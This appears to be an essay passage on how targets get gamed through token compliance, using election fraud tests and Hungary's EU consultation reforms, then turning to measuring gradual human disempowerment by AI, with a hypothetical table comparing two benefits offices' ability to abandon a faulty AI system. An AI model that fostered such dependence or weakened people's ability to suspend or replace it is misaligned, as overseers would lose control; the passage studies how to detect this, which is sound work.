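Knutsen and colleagues give an example from election monitoring. Researchers can look for fraud in the digits of reported vote counts, because officials who invent results tend to choose some digits too often. Once the method became public, officials could avoid detection by inventing more random numbers. The test could then find fewer suspicious results even if fraud had not fallen.

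Hungary under Viktor Orbán shows what can happen when public consultation becomes a target. In December 2022 the European Union (EU) suspended about €6.3 billion of funding over concerns about the rule of law, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights organisation, explains. The EU also set 27 conditions, called super milestones, for Hungary's share of a separate recovery fund. To obtain EU money, Hungary adopted reforms that included changes to its rules on consulting the public about draft laws. In autumn 2022 the government had rushed five reform bills through parliament without public consultation.

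Public consultation on Hungarian laws remained poor after the rules changed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) found that the 2022 amendments had left the core weaknesses of consultation in place. In a separate publication, the Committee (2025) described the country's progress on the EU's conditions as, in many instances, "merely formal". K-Monitor (2023), an anti-corruption group, had predicted that many of the measures would at best meet the milestones on paper. Both groups were critics of the government, but the European Commission also found in 2025 that the consultation requirements did not apply to some important ways of making law.

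A better target would be harder to meet through token compliance. A government required to open 90 per cent of its bills to public comment could, out of 100 bills, consult on 90 minor ones and pass the ten important ones without consultation. An auditor could instead select bills at random after they pass, with important bills more likely to be chosen, and check whether any provision changed because of an objection that the government had at first resisted.

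Multiplying the scores for the steps, rather than averaging them, also helps. A government that publishes everything (1), makes commenting easy (0.9), never changes a bill (0) and would faithfully carry out any change it agreed to (0.9) has an average of 0.7 but a product of 0. It can raise the product only by sometimes changing a bill.

### What AI adoption figures leave out

People who worry that AI will gradually take over human decisions face the same problem of choosing what to count. *Tracking AI Influence* is an online dashboard that gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, to give early warning if institutions come to depend on AI and stop serving people. Rising use, a natural indicator to track, does not show whether people have lost control.

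The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost power, and may be getting more of what they want. It suggests also interviewing users and checking how well they can predict what a system will do. Having many options is not enough, since someone whom an AI gave a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons would not have gained much power.

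Adoption figures also don't show whether people could take a task back. In the table, two hypothetical benefits offices let an AI system decide the same share of applications. Each chance in the table is conditional on the previous step having succeeded.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the AI system decides | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that staff notice a serious fault | 0.8 | 0.8 |
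| Chance that managers then suspend the system | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the office can do the work without it | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the office can end its reliance on a faulty system | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Office A still has trained staff who decide some applications every week, and it keeps its records in a form that other suppliers' software can read. Office B dismissed its assessors and stores everything in the supplier's system. Both would count equally on a dashboard of AI adoption. An auditor could tell them apart by suspending the system, without telling the office or the supplier the date in advance, and counting how many applications staff could decide correctly.

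Adoption figures are more useful for estimating how much power-holders still need people's work. Office B's assessors can no longer slow the office down by striking, whether or not it could one day replace its software. The figures should still separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more productive. A firm whose engineers each do twice as much with AI may lose more than before when one of them leaves.
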